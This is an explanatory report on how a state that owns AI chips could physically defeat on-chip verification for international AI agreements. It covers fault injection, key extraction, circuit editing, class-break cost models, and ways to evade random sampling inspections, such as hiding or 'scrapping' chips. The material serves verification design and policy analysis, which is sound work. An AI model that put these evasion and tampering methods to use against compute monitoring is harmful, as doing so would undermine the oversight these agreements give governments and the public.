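# Physical tampering by states against on-chip AI verification

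## How a chip can verify its own use, and why its owner may attack it

On-chip AI verification uses circuits in or beside AI chips to show an outside party how those chips have been used. Researchers propose it for international agreements on AI, where it would serve some of the same purposes as seals and cameras in nuclear inspections. For example, a state that had promised not to train models above a certain size would offer records from its own chips as proof. No treaty works this way yet. The problem is that the state making the promise also owns the chips, keeps them in its own buildings, and has laboratories where it can take them apart.

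Chips interest people who think about such agreements because they are hard to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms spread around the world at almost no cost. An AI chip, by contrast, is a physical object from a supply chain with very few firms. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC fabricates them, and ASML builds machines that TSMC needs. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

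### What an agreement might ask of chips

The Verifier checks compliance, and the Prover is the party whose chips it checks. In an agreement between two powers, each state would play both roles.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the Verifier two tasks. The first is to confirm that the Prover has described its declared computing accurately, including that a given model came from a given training run and got the safety test results claimed for it. The second is to confirm that no large-scale use goes undeclared, which means accounting for the use of every known data centre and finding any hidden ones. Both tasks cover only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

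A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100-class chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a long training run might achieve 40% of that rate. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would then take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 100,000 chips running for a month or 10,000 chips for nearly ten months. To enforce a limit at that level, a Verifier needs accurate counts from a great many chips over a long time, and a Prover who wants to cheat has to falsify the counts on thousands of them.

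O'Gara and colleagues discuss other things that agreements could require. These include licenses, without which a chip would not work, and reports on where a chip is. Agreements could also require reports on how many chips the owner has wired together, since frontier training needs very fast links between them.

### One report, from the chip to the Verifier

A verification block is the circuit, on or beside an AI chip, that reports, measures or limits what the chip does. To make its reports believable, it needs a secret key, a long random number that only this chip holds. The Verifier keeps the matching public key on a list. The chip signs a message with its secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the chip. Changing one digit of the message makes the signature invalid. An attestation is a signed statement about a chip's identity, firmware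 or workload. The root of trust is the small part of the chip whose correct behaviour everything else depends on. It typically includes the storage for the key and the first code that runs at power-up.

Suppose a Prover declares that a chip was idle for most of last week, and the Verifier wants to check. A busy chip would have performed around 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. The Verifier sends the chip a fresh random number *n*. The chip creates a report *R* = (*n*, *d*, *h*, *c*, *t*), where *d* is its identity, *h* a fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), *c* the count of operations and *t* the time on its clock. It signs *R* with the secret key and returns both the report and the signature. The Verifier accepts if the signature matches the public key, *n* is the number it just sent, *h* belongs to an approved version, and *c* over the period *t* agrees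 with what the Prover declared.

The mathematics of signatures is about the most solid part of this. The physical parts are where the report can go wrong, roughly in the order in which the chip builds it:

1. At power-up the root of trust compares the firmware with the approved version. A disturbance at the right instant, for instance in the supply voltage, can make a chip skip a comparison. Altered firmware then runs and puts the approved fingerprint in its reports. Engineers call this kind of attack fault injection.
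2. A counter adds up the operations. If someone cuts or reroutes the connection between the arithmetic units and the counter, *c* comes out low. Every later step works as designed, and the Verifier receives a genuine signature on a false number.
3. The count and the clock have to survive a loss of power. An owner who can set the counter back, or make the clock run fast, can pass off a week of heavy work as light use.
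4. The chip signs. An owner who has read out the secret key no longer needs the chip for this, because any computer can sign reports in the chip's name while the chip itself does something else.
5. The report crosses the Prover's network. Tampering here gains the Prover little, since the Prover can delay or block a signed report but cannot alter it unnoticed.
6. The Verifier looks up the public key. The list is only as good as the factory behind it. If the Prover had a hand in manufacture, someone may have kept a second copy of the key. Someone may also have built in a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit itself, and then the chip has produced false reports since its first day.

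A license works in the opposite direction. The Verifier, or a body that both sides accept, signs a permission that covers a period or an amount of work. The chip checks the signature and stops when the permission runs out. Copying the licensing body's key would defeat the scheme, because the owner could then forge licenses. The owner might also defeat it without forging a license, by tampering with the yes-or-no signal that carries the result of the check to the circuits that do the work, and holding it at yes.

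Location checks add a measurement made outside the chip. A server at a known place sends a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after *T* milliseconds puts the responding device within about 100 × *T* kilometres. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, or about a third of a millisecond in reply time, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but physics prevents making it look closer. However, the timing only locates whatever holds the key, so a computer at the approved address can use a stolen key to answer for a chip in another country.

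### Three ways to build the block

Data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, already contain some of these parts. They have secure boot, which checks firmware at power-up. Newer ones also have Confidential Computing, which shields a customer's data while the chip works on it and signs an attestation that the customer can check before the work starts. Companies pay for these features because they help against hackers. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could give the clearest view of what a chip does and, eventually, the smallest margins of error. These features would also be the cheapest way to start, since a verification scheme could build on a root of trust already in the chip.

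Another approach replaces the single security module with many small circuits placed among the arithmetic units. Each circuit checks the license and can stop the part of the chip around it, so disabling one would free only a fraction of the computing power. Designers must include these circuits before the chip is manufactured, so they can't be added to chips that states already own.

The third design puts a separate processor next to the AI chip, seals both in an enclosure, and relies little on the chip's own security. The best-known version is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The separate processor monitors data passing between AI chips and compares it with what the owner has declared, while the enclosure is meant to detect anyone who opens it. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEGs with network taps, devices that intercept traffic between chips and that both sides have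 vetted. They write that some taps could be added to existing chips, but that the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip.

### What "tamper-proof" would have to mean

All of these designs depend on the owner being unable to change the hardware, or at least unable to do so secretly. People have used four similar terms loosely, which makes it hard to tell which of these two protections a proposal offers. Tamper-proof hardware is hardware that no relevant attacker can tamper with. Tamper-resistant hardware makes tampering costly enough to stop some attackers. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that tampering has happened, like a seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper-responding hardware reacts when it detects an attack, for example by erasing its keys beyond recovery (zeroization) or disabling the chip.

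Whether a device is tamper-proof or only tamper-resistant depends on the attacker. A payment terminal may be tamper-proof against the shopkeeper who rents it but only tamper-resistant against a national laboratory. The other two terms describe mechanisms. Evidence of tampering is useful only if an inspector looks at the chip, and a response to tampering works only if the attacker can't disable the detector first.

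### The owner as the suspect

Most chip security protects an owner against outsiders. A bank that runs a server, for example, wants to keep its cryptographic keys secret, so it locks the room, investigates odd behaviour and replaces any chip model found to have a flaw. The hardware only has to withstand attacks that get past these precautions.

In verification, by contrast, the chip's owner, the Prover, may be the attacker. It controls the room, power supply, cooling and network, and has no wish to report its own break-in. It has no deadline, and can buy a hundred spare chips and destroy them while learning how to attack, before it touches one that reports to the Verifier.

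Makers of game consoles and pay-television cards have long sold hardware to people they do not fully trust, and those people have often defeated its protections. Confidential Computing is a partial precedent, because it protects a cloud customer from the company that runs the data centre. But its makers generally promise protection against software attacks and exclude an attacker who takes the chip to a well-equipped laboratory. An arms-control agreement has to assume that attacker. In what might be called the treaty-grade threat model, the attacker is a state that owns the chips, can spend heavily and may control part of the supply chain. O'Gara and colleagues set nearly the same standard, calling robust anti-tamper techniques essential against attackers potentially up to the level of states.

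Baker and colleagues doubt that both sides could simply agree to rely on the security features that AI chips already have. They name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for the on-chip approach, and they warn that states may have to replace insecure chips altogether. The unsolved problems they list explain their doubt. Someone has to be able to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches the design files. Otherwise, even if the design is open and flawless, there is no evidence that the chip follows it. Someone also has to write designs for secure boot, Confidential Computing and on-chip tamper protection that outsiders on both sides can read and vet, and chip companies have to adopt those designs in their leading products. Even on hardware that everyone trusts, the Verifier still has to work out what a program does when its owner has reason to disguise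 it.

Leaving any one of these problems unsolved undoes the work on the others. For example, even a perfect scan of a badly designed root of trust shows only that the factory followed the design.

The Prover has reasonable fears of its own. A rival helped specify the verification block, which sits inside the Prover's most valuable computers and might leak secrets or switch the machines off in a crisis. Baker and colleagues want any enforcement action to require approval from several parties for this kind of reason. The fear also gives an honest Prover a motive to open some chips and look for backdoors, using largely the same instruments a cheat would use. An agreement would therefore have to say who may open which chips and who may watch.

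Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every implementation challenge they identified. The on-chip layer is also one of six in their scheme. The others are network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews of staff and national intelligence. If the layers are independent, a Prover who defeats the chips still has to get past the other five. But their evidence is a literature review and 18 expert interviews, which is enough to show that a solution is conceivable but not that it would survive a determined attack. They say the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably remain open to circumvention until the research makes substantial progress.

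### What exists in late 2026

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers who have started building technology to check what data centres do. Governments have acted on the narrower problem of smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

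The Chip Security Act is the main American bill on tracking. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Shortly before, one of its backers, the physicist and congressman Bill Foster, told Reuters that he also wanted chips without a proper license to be kept from starting up, which would apply the licensing idea to export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* entry on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

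That same March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But in November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this," but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

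On November 30, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location from server telemetry and message delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). This can expose a reseller who ships chips to the wrong country, but it offers much less protection against an owner with a laboratory, because the owner runs the servers that send the telemetry.

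As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is close to passing but is not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing had already objected in July, when a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington told Chow (2026), for *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that the United States should stop "politicising" and "weaponising" trade and technology. Under a treaty, by contrast, the state under scrutiny would have agreed to the checks.

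The bill also requires far less than a treaty would. The version that the House committee passed gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of this mechanism, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. The department could therefore satisfy the law without requiring new circuitry. The mechanism has to reveal illegal diversion only as far as practicable, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect.

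## How many chips a state must alter, at what cost and risk of detection

To judge whether a verification block would withstand a state that owns the chips and can spend heavily, a designer needs to know how much the state would spend, how many chips it must alter before it gains anything, and whether it minds being caught. A government that has decided to leave an agreement has little reason to hide its tampering, but one that wants to cheat while staying in must keep its tampering with thousands of chips hidden, perhaps for years.

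### Four descriptions of the attacker

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts attackers in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by how much they spend and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very significant sums and don't care who finds out. O'Gara and colleagues use the same scheme.

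*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers by identity and capability. Commercial firms mostly look for weak firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-resourced non-state groups can use equipment that anyone can buy to disturb a chip's voltage or read its side channels (information that leaks through timing, power use or emissions). States can also remove a chip's package, probe its wiring, and cut or add connections with a focused ion beam (FIB), a laboratory instrument that edits circuits at very small scale.

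In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) defends a design that spreads thousands of small license-checking circuits across each chip. The main attacker Petrie considers is a non-state group running a secret project of about $1 billion to unlock chips. A more ambitious version of the threat model adds a state that unlocks chips openly, may have helped to make them, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

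*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft, gives the most concrete figures. An operation in its top category has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Only a handful of operations get that priority. An operation in the next category down has about 100 people, a year and $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 of these annually. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to research know-how and keeps the category definitions unchanged.

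In all these descriptions, the worst attacker is a state or has a state's budget. RAND and Petrie both describe an attacker with a billion dollars, although Petrie's is private. But each description leaves something out. Ansari's tiers don't include budgets or numbers of chips. RAND mostly considers a foreign thief, who must get into someone else's systems and needs to succeed only once, whereas a Prover already has physical access but may need to succeed thousands of times. Petrie includes no covert state attacker, only a covert non-state attacker and a state that acts openly. CNAS assigns the largest budgets to attackers who no longer try to hide.

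The most serious threat to an agreement is a state that has RAND's top budget, owns the chips, and badly wants not to be caught. None of these schemes quite covers that combination. Ansari comes closest by recommending tamper evidence against states, since this only deters a state that wants to keep its tampering secret.

### What the state wants from the chips

A Prover might want to copy keys out of its chips and use them to forge reports. It would have to keep the copying secret for as long as it wanted the forgeries to be believed, because a Verifier who suspected a copy would remove the key from its list. It would also need a working chip afterward. If reading the key destroys the chip, the Prover can sign convincing reports but has no chip on which to run hidden computation, unless it has an unmonitored one to put in the same slot.

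A state that is breaking out of an agreement can disable a limit, such as a license check, in the open. It can retry after failures and ignore any evidence it leaves. Its main constraint is time, because the other side will respond once it notices. But a state that wants to exceed the limit while claiming to respect it has to hide the tampering carefully.

The hardest aim for a state is to keep a verification block running while making it report falsely. The block must still answer fresh challenges, name the approved firmware, and produce counts consistent with what the Verifier learns from power meters and other sources. The physical change also stays in the chip, where an inspector might find it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry in software meant to recognise forbidden workloads. An overt adversary can keep modifying a workload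 until the software passes it, but a covert one risks a later version of the software finding the deception in old logs. A state that alters hardware runs the same risk, since inspectors with better microscopes could examine the same chip years later.

The number of chips a state must alter also depends on its aim. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that getting around rules on AI development would take many compromised chips. Breaking rules on deployment, or on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), could start with a few, and extracting a powerful model from the protected system might take only one.

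To prevent large-scale misuse, Petrie's design is meant to stop anyone from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. This is a reasonable benchmark, if anything a low one, because 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations, and O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as typical of frontier training.

### Fixed cost and cost per chip

A simple model of the attacker's bill is

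*C* = *F* + *N* × *c*

where *C* is the total, *F* the fixed cost of developing the attack, *N* the number of chips and *c* the cost of applying the attack to each one. The fixed cost covers the laboratory, the staff, the time spent working out the design and the chips they destroy while learning. The cost per chip covers labour, time on instruments and accidents. If the procedure ruins one chip in three, for instance, every usable chip has to carry the price of half a ruined one.

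A class break is an attack that, once developed, works on every chip of the same design at little further cost. Suppose a manufacturer had put the same secret key in every chip of a model. Reading the key out of one chip might be very expensive, but the chips' owner could then sign reports for all of them. The fixed cost *F* of such an attack is large, and the cost per chip *c* is close to zero. When an attack must be repeated on each chip, such as rerouting a connection by hand, most of the cost is in *c*.

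In an invented example, the class break costs $200 million to develop and $100 per chip to apply, while the chip-by-chip attack costs $20 million to develop and $50,000 per chip to apply.

| Chips altered | Class break | Chip-by-chip attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 million | $25 million |
| 10,000 | $201 million | $520 million |
| 100,000 | $210 million | $5.02 billion |

Working on each chip separately costs the state less than looking for a class break up to about 3,600 chips, and more above that number. A Prover who needs 10,000 chips or more therefore has a strong reason to fund research into a class break.

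Designers can try to limit how many chips a state can compromise with the same research. Petrie recommends that any secrets stored on a chip be unique, so that reading them from one chip doesn't unlock others, and that different batches use different licensing keys, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chip designs so that a successful attack would work on only a fraction of all chips. They also see some protection in the industry's pace, because attackers have to start again if a new generation arrives every two years with the old flaws fixed. In the model, attackers pay *F* once for each design. But a state can keep its old chips running, so a break in an old generation stays useful until those chips wear out or must be retired under the agreement.

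Giving each chip a unique key adds limited protection if the same disturbance, applied at the same point in a chip's operation, extracts the key from any chip of that model. The attacker must still tamper with every chip, but only by repeating a cheap, well-rehearsed step, so the attack is a class break for most purposes.

*F* may also be lower for states than an outsider would guess. RAND warns against pricing an attack from scratch, for example by assuming that a certain kind of browser flaw costs $500,000 to buy or develop. States maintain such tools and reuse them many times, so later attacks cost far less than the first. Chip manufacturers need laboratories to find out why chips fail, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that the same methods make attacks on chips easier. A state with a semiconductor industry has already paid for some of the equipment these methods require.

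In the model, the budget also limits *c*, the cost of altering each chip. An operation with $1 billion and a target of 10,000 chips can spend at most $100,000 on each, or $50,000 if half the money goes on development. An operation in RAND's next category down has $10 million, so it could spend at most $1,000 per chip, with nothing left for development. It could apply a class break someone else had found, but it probably couldn't edit the chips one at a time.

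### The chance that a random sample exposes the tampering

A covert attacker's risk of detection also grows with *N*. Aarne and Petrie focus on detection because they assume that states can deter detectable attacks by threatening to retaliate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors check a small random sample of chips against the intended design.

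Let *f* be the share of chips that the Prover has altered, and *q* the chance that an examination of an altered chip finds the change. An inspector who draws one chip at random then has a chance *fq* of exposing the Prover, and a chance 1 − *fq* of finding nothing. If the inspector draws *k* chips, and the examinations succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding nothing in any of them is (1 − *fq*)^*k*. So the chance of detection is

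*P* = 1 − (1 − *fq*)^*k*

If a Prover has altered 10,000 chips out of a million (*f* = 0.01) and the Verifier samples 300, then with perfect examinations *P* = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If an examination finds the change only half the time, *P* = 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The Verifier could get back to 95% by sampling about 600 chips, or by sampling another 300 the following year.

| Altered chips in a million | Detection with 300 samples, *q* = 1 | Detection with 300 samples, *q* = 0.5 |
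|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching the large-scale cheating that training requires and almost useless against a Prover who needs a few chips.

The sample size depends on the share of chips altered, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet itself. For a 90% chance of detection, *k* has to be about 2.3 ÷ (*fq*), which is 230 chips in the example with perfect examinations. If the fleet grows while the Prover still needs only 10,000 chips, *f* shrinks and the sample has to grow in proportion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a deliberately extreme case in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of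 detection. The upper figure is about three and a half times the number of seals and other items that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks each year, which the paper estimates at roughly 165,000. That would require a large inspectorate, but states have paid for one of roughly that scale before.

Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body test about one in every thousand finished devices at the factory. They calculate that a saboteur who tried to get 1,000 compromised devices past these tests would have a 63% chance of being caught. If there were 10,000 compromised devices, the testers would almost certainly pick at least one. But factory tests can't detect tampering by a chip's owner after delivery. To detect that, inspectors have to sample chips from working data centres, where several assumptions are harder to satisfy.

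The most important condition for sampling is that the Prover can't choose the sample or hide chips from it. The Verifier needs a complete list of chips and has to pick from it unpredictably. If the Prover keeps its altered chips in a building left off the list, the altered fraction *f* is zero among the chips inspectors can reach, and no sample will find any. The Prover also mustn't be able to swap a chip after the inspectors have named it. Copied keys make swapping easier, because a clean spare can produce an altered chip's signature, so inspectors need a way to identify a chip that doesn't rely on its signature. Finally, the Prover could claim that an altered chip had failed and been scrapped. Some chips in a fleet of a million really will have failed, so unless the Prover has to produce the remains, it can make this claim about any chip it doesn't want inspected.

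This calculation assumes that examinations fail independently, but they may not. Suppose *q* = 0.5 because the inspectors' method detects half of all possible alterations and misses the other half. The Prover has probably used the same alteration on all its chips, so either every examination can find it or none can. The chance of detection with 300 samples is then about 48% instead of 78%, and no number of samples could raise it above 50%. Using several methods of examination would improve the chance of detection more than examining more chips.

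The formula also assumes that the Prover has to alter every chip it wants to misuse. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an encryption scheme in which each chip holds temporary keys for the chips that send it data, so one compromised chip could read or imitate transmissions from all those senders. If each altered chip let the Prover falsify the records of eight chips, it would need to alter only 1,250 chips to misuse 10,000, and an examination of 300 chips that never missed an alteration would catch it only 31% of the time. The proposed mitigation is for chips to occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their own permanent keys, which the compromised chip doesn't have.

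Large samples also raise the risk of falsely accusing an honest Prover. If examiners wrongly flag 1% of untouched chips, a sample of 300 from a compliant state will produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. A Verifier would need to re-examine flagged chips more carefully before accusing anyone.

### Whether chip-by-chip attacks scale

Ansari argues that physical attacks on individual chips "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of them is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". Ansari therefore considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, since one change at the factory can affect a whole production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single countermeasure protects well enough against supply-chain compromise.

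Several considerations support Ansari on circuit editing. The work is delicate, some chips won't survive it, and Petrie's design would multiply the number of edits each chip needs. Instruments are also a bottleneck. A hundred of them, each running 8,000 hours a year, could spend 80 hours on each of 10,000 chips in a year. If the procedure takes longer, the state needs more instruments or more than a year. The risk of detection also rises with the number of chips altered and technicians involved, because random sampling is more likely to find an altered chip and more people could reveal the operation.

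But the judgment "economically implausible" depends on the cost per chip, which Ansari doesn't give. A $1 billion operation could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. That is several times the roughly $30,000 for which an H100 has sold, so a state that could buy undeclared chips would do that instead. Under an agreement that tracks every chip from the factory, it might not have that choice, and would then weigh the cost of editing against the value of the forbidden computing. Some states could afford $1 billion. RAND puts the US Defense Department's 2020 budget for cyber operations at $3.7 billion or more. Ansari is right about a state willing to spend $1 billion on 10,000 chips only if editing costs well over $100,000 per chip, takes too long, or ruins too many chips. Any of these may be true of current designs, but somebody has to measure them.

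A more basic problem is that Ansari lists full reverse engineering among the attacks that don't scale, but a state only has to do it once. The same is true of opening a few dozen chips to find a shared secret or to learn exactly when to disturb the voltage. These methods are expensive for a single chip, but their cost belongs in *F*, and they can produce a class break. Ansari also puts voltage attacks within reach of non-state groups with commercial tools. If a state's laboratory could turn one of these attacks into a routine that a technician or robot applies in minutes, the claim that it doesn't scale would no longer hold for that chip design.

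Some evidence suggests that hardware can be modified piece by piece on an industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Rebuilding a card is far easier than changing circuits inside a chip, so the case shows only that a labour cost per unit needn't stop anyone from processing a great many units. O'Gara and colleagues also observe that FIBs and the electron microscopes used to image chips are getting cheaper. But chip features are shrinking and layers of wiring are multiplying, which makes the right spot harder to find.

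Ansari's claim is plausible for circuit edits on a chip with unique keys and many separate checks, but much weaker for physical attacks in general. A published attack on a recent AI chip that took hours, left most chips working and needed no rare skill would overturn it even for circuit edits. Some aims also don't require an attack that scales. A state that wants to get one model out of the protected system could alter five chips by hand at almost any price, and a perfect examination of 300 chips from a fleet of a million would have about a 0.15% chance of finding any of them.

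## Opening a chip to read or alter its circuits

In an invasive attack, the attacker opens a chip's package and works directly on the silicon inside. Most of the methods come from failure analysis, which chipmakers use to find out why a chip fails. *Physical attacks through the chip backside* (2021) reviews two decades of research in which attackers used these methods to bypass security chips' protections and extract their secrets.

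A chip is a thin piece of silicon with transistors on one face. Layers of metal wiring above the transistors connect them, and most high-performance chips have more than ten of these layers. Engineers call the wired side the front and the bare silicon side the back, and an attacker can reach the circuits from either side.

### The stages of an attack

A full attack starts with removing the chip's package and ends with changing its wiring, but an attacker who only wants to read a signal can stop before changing the wiring.

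| Stage | Equipment and skill | What it destroys | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the package (decapping) | Small chemical or mechanical workshop; moderate skill | The package or lid, and sometimes the chip | A damaged or replaced package |
| Imaging the layers | Polishing tools and an electron microscope; trained staff | The whole chip | A chip missing from the inventory |
| Recovering the circuit | Computers and experienced circuit analysts | Nothing | None |
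| Probing signals | Needle station, laser microscope or electron beam; high skill | A little silicon or wiring, or nothing | Holes and contact pads from needles; almost nothing from a laser |
| Editing connections | FIB workstation and a map of the circuit; very high skill | The material at the edit, and the chip if the edit fails | A permanent cut or added metal |

Decapping is the cheapest stage, but *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) warns that it can damage a chip beyond repair. High-performance processors usually sit face down in their packages, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler. Removing the cooler and lid therefore exposes the back without any work on the silicon.

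To image a chip, an attacker strips its layers one at a time and photographs each under a microscope. Software then joins the pictures and traces the wires, and analysts work out what each group of transistors does. A state that helped design the chip can skip both stages because it already has the layout. A state can also skip them if an agreement opens the verification block's design to both sides, as Baker and colleagues want. Sharing the design does the Verifier little harm, since a state with an electron microscope would recover the layout anyway.

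Probing means reading signals while the chip runs. The oldest method, microprobing, puts a tiny needle on a wire. Newer methods need no contact. In laser voltage probing, an infrared laser shone through the back of the chip reaches the transistors because silicon is nearly transparent to infrared light. The reflection changes slightly with the transistors' voltage. Transistors also emit a few photons when they switch, which an infrared camera can detect.

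A focused ion beam (FIB) edits connections by firing ions at the chip. The ions either cut a wire by knocking material away or react with a gas to deposit new metal or insulator. Chip designers use these edits to test a correction before they pay for a new production run.

### Reading a secret or changing a circuit

A chip opened to read a secret only has to survive until the secret is extracted, but a chip with an edited circuit has to keep working at full speed for as long as the cheating lasts. The edit also leaves a physical trace in the silicon, while a stolen key leaves none on the computer that uses it.

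Petrie's design takes advantage of the difference between reading a circuit and altering it. Each security block checks licenses against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. A public key can't create licenses, so the block has no secret to steal, and an attacker has to alter it instead.

A verification block that reports on a chip's use can't avoid secrets in this way, because it needs a secret key to sign its reports. Even the licensing design may need some secrets. Petrie suggests adding blocks that hold secret keys or long lists of secret bits in antifuses, in case someone breaks the public-key mathematics. An antifuse is a memory cell that the manufacturer writes once, by breaking through a very thin layer of insulation.

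The chip industry has long considered antifuses close to unreadable. Synopsys, which designed the antifuse memory in Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, has advertised the memory's contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. The security company IOActive used a focused ion beam (FIB) to image the bits stored in that memory and concluded that the industry's belief was wrong (*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, 2025). The attack assumes an expert with a FIB, an electron microscope and equipment for stripping chips, which a state would have.

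Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, accept that someone who holds a GPU might extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead, and re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. If the method also works on large fleets and against deliberate imitation, a stolen key alone would no longer let another computer impersonate the chip.

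### Attacks that researchers have published

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, showed how to read the secrets of an Infineon security chip. The chip belonged to the SLE 66PE family, which included chips that stored keys for personal computers and others used in Microsoft's Xbox 360. According to GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010), Tarnovsky bought chips for pennies each, stripped some to map their layers, and used a focused ion beam (FIB) to get through the protective wire mesh on an intact one. He then placed a needle on the internal data connection and read unencrypted code.

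GCN reports that the work took six months and had a commercial cost of about $200,000, while *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reports about nine months. Tarnovsky could then get into another chip in six or seven hours. In the cost model, *F* was about $200,000 and *c* was less than a day's work. At that speed, about eight workstations, each running 8,000 hours a year, could process 10,000 chips in a year.

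Infineon had known that such an attack was possible. Its vice president Joerg Borchert called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer", according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. That argument is reasonable when each customer fears losing one laptop, but a Prover owns all its chips and can repeat the procedure on as many as it likes.

Tarnovsky went in through the front of the chip, where designers put their defences. *Breaking and entering through the silicon* (Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues, 2013), which Tarnovsky co-wrote, described attacks through the back. Nedospasov explained the reason in a talk listed in the 2013 programme of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Manufacturers had buried sensitive signals under many layers of metal, but an attacker could still probe wires and single transistors from the back, or set and reset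 fuses. The talk's summary concluded that chipmakers could do little to stop such attacks at the time. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) still found little or no protection on the back.

Laser attacks then made much of the cutting unnecessary. In 2016 Lohrke and Tajik published what they believed was the first use of laser voltage probing against a secure chip. They attacked a key generator set up as a proof of concept on a 60 nm FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures by loading a file. This left open whether the method would work on a commercial product whose internal design the attacker didn't know.

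*On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a 28 nm FPGA, which lecture slides from TU Graz (2021) identify as a Xilinx Kintex-7. The FPGA decrypts its configuration file internally, and the researchers read the decrypted data through the back of the silicon. They estimated that an attacker would need less than 10 working days to do the optical analysis and work out the relevant circuits. They didn't have to thin or polish the silicon, so the attack would leave very little for an inspector to find.

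The laser could only resolve details of about 1 micrometre, more than 30 times the 28 nm in the manufacturing process's name. But an attacker may still be able to read a signal from a blurred spot covering many transistors if the signal switches at a recognisable moment or nearby transistors are inactive.

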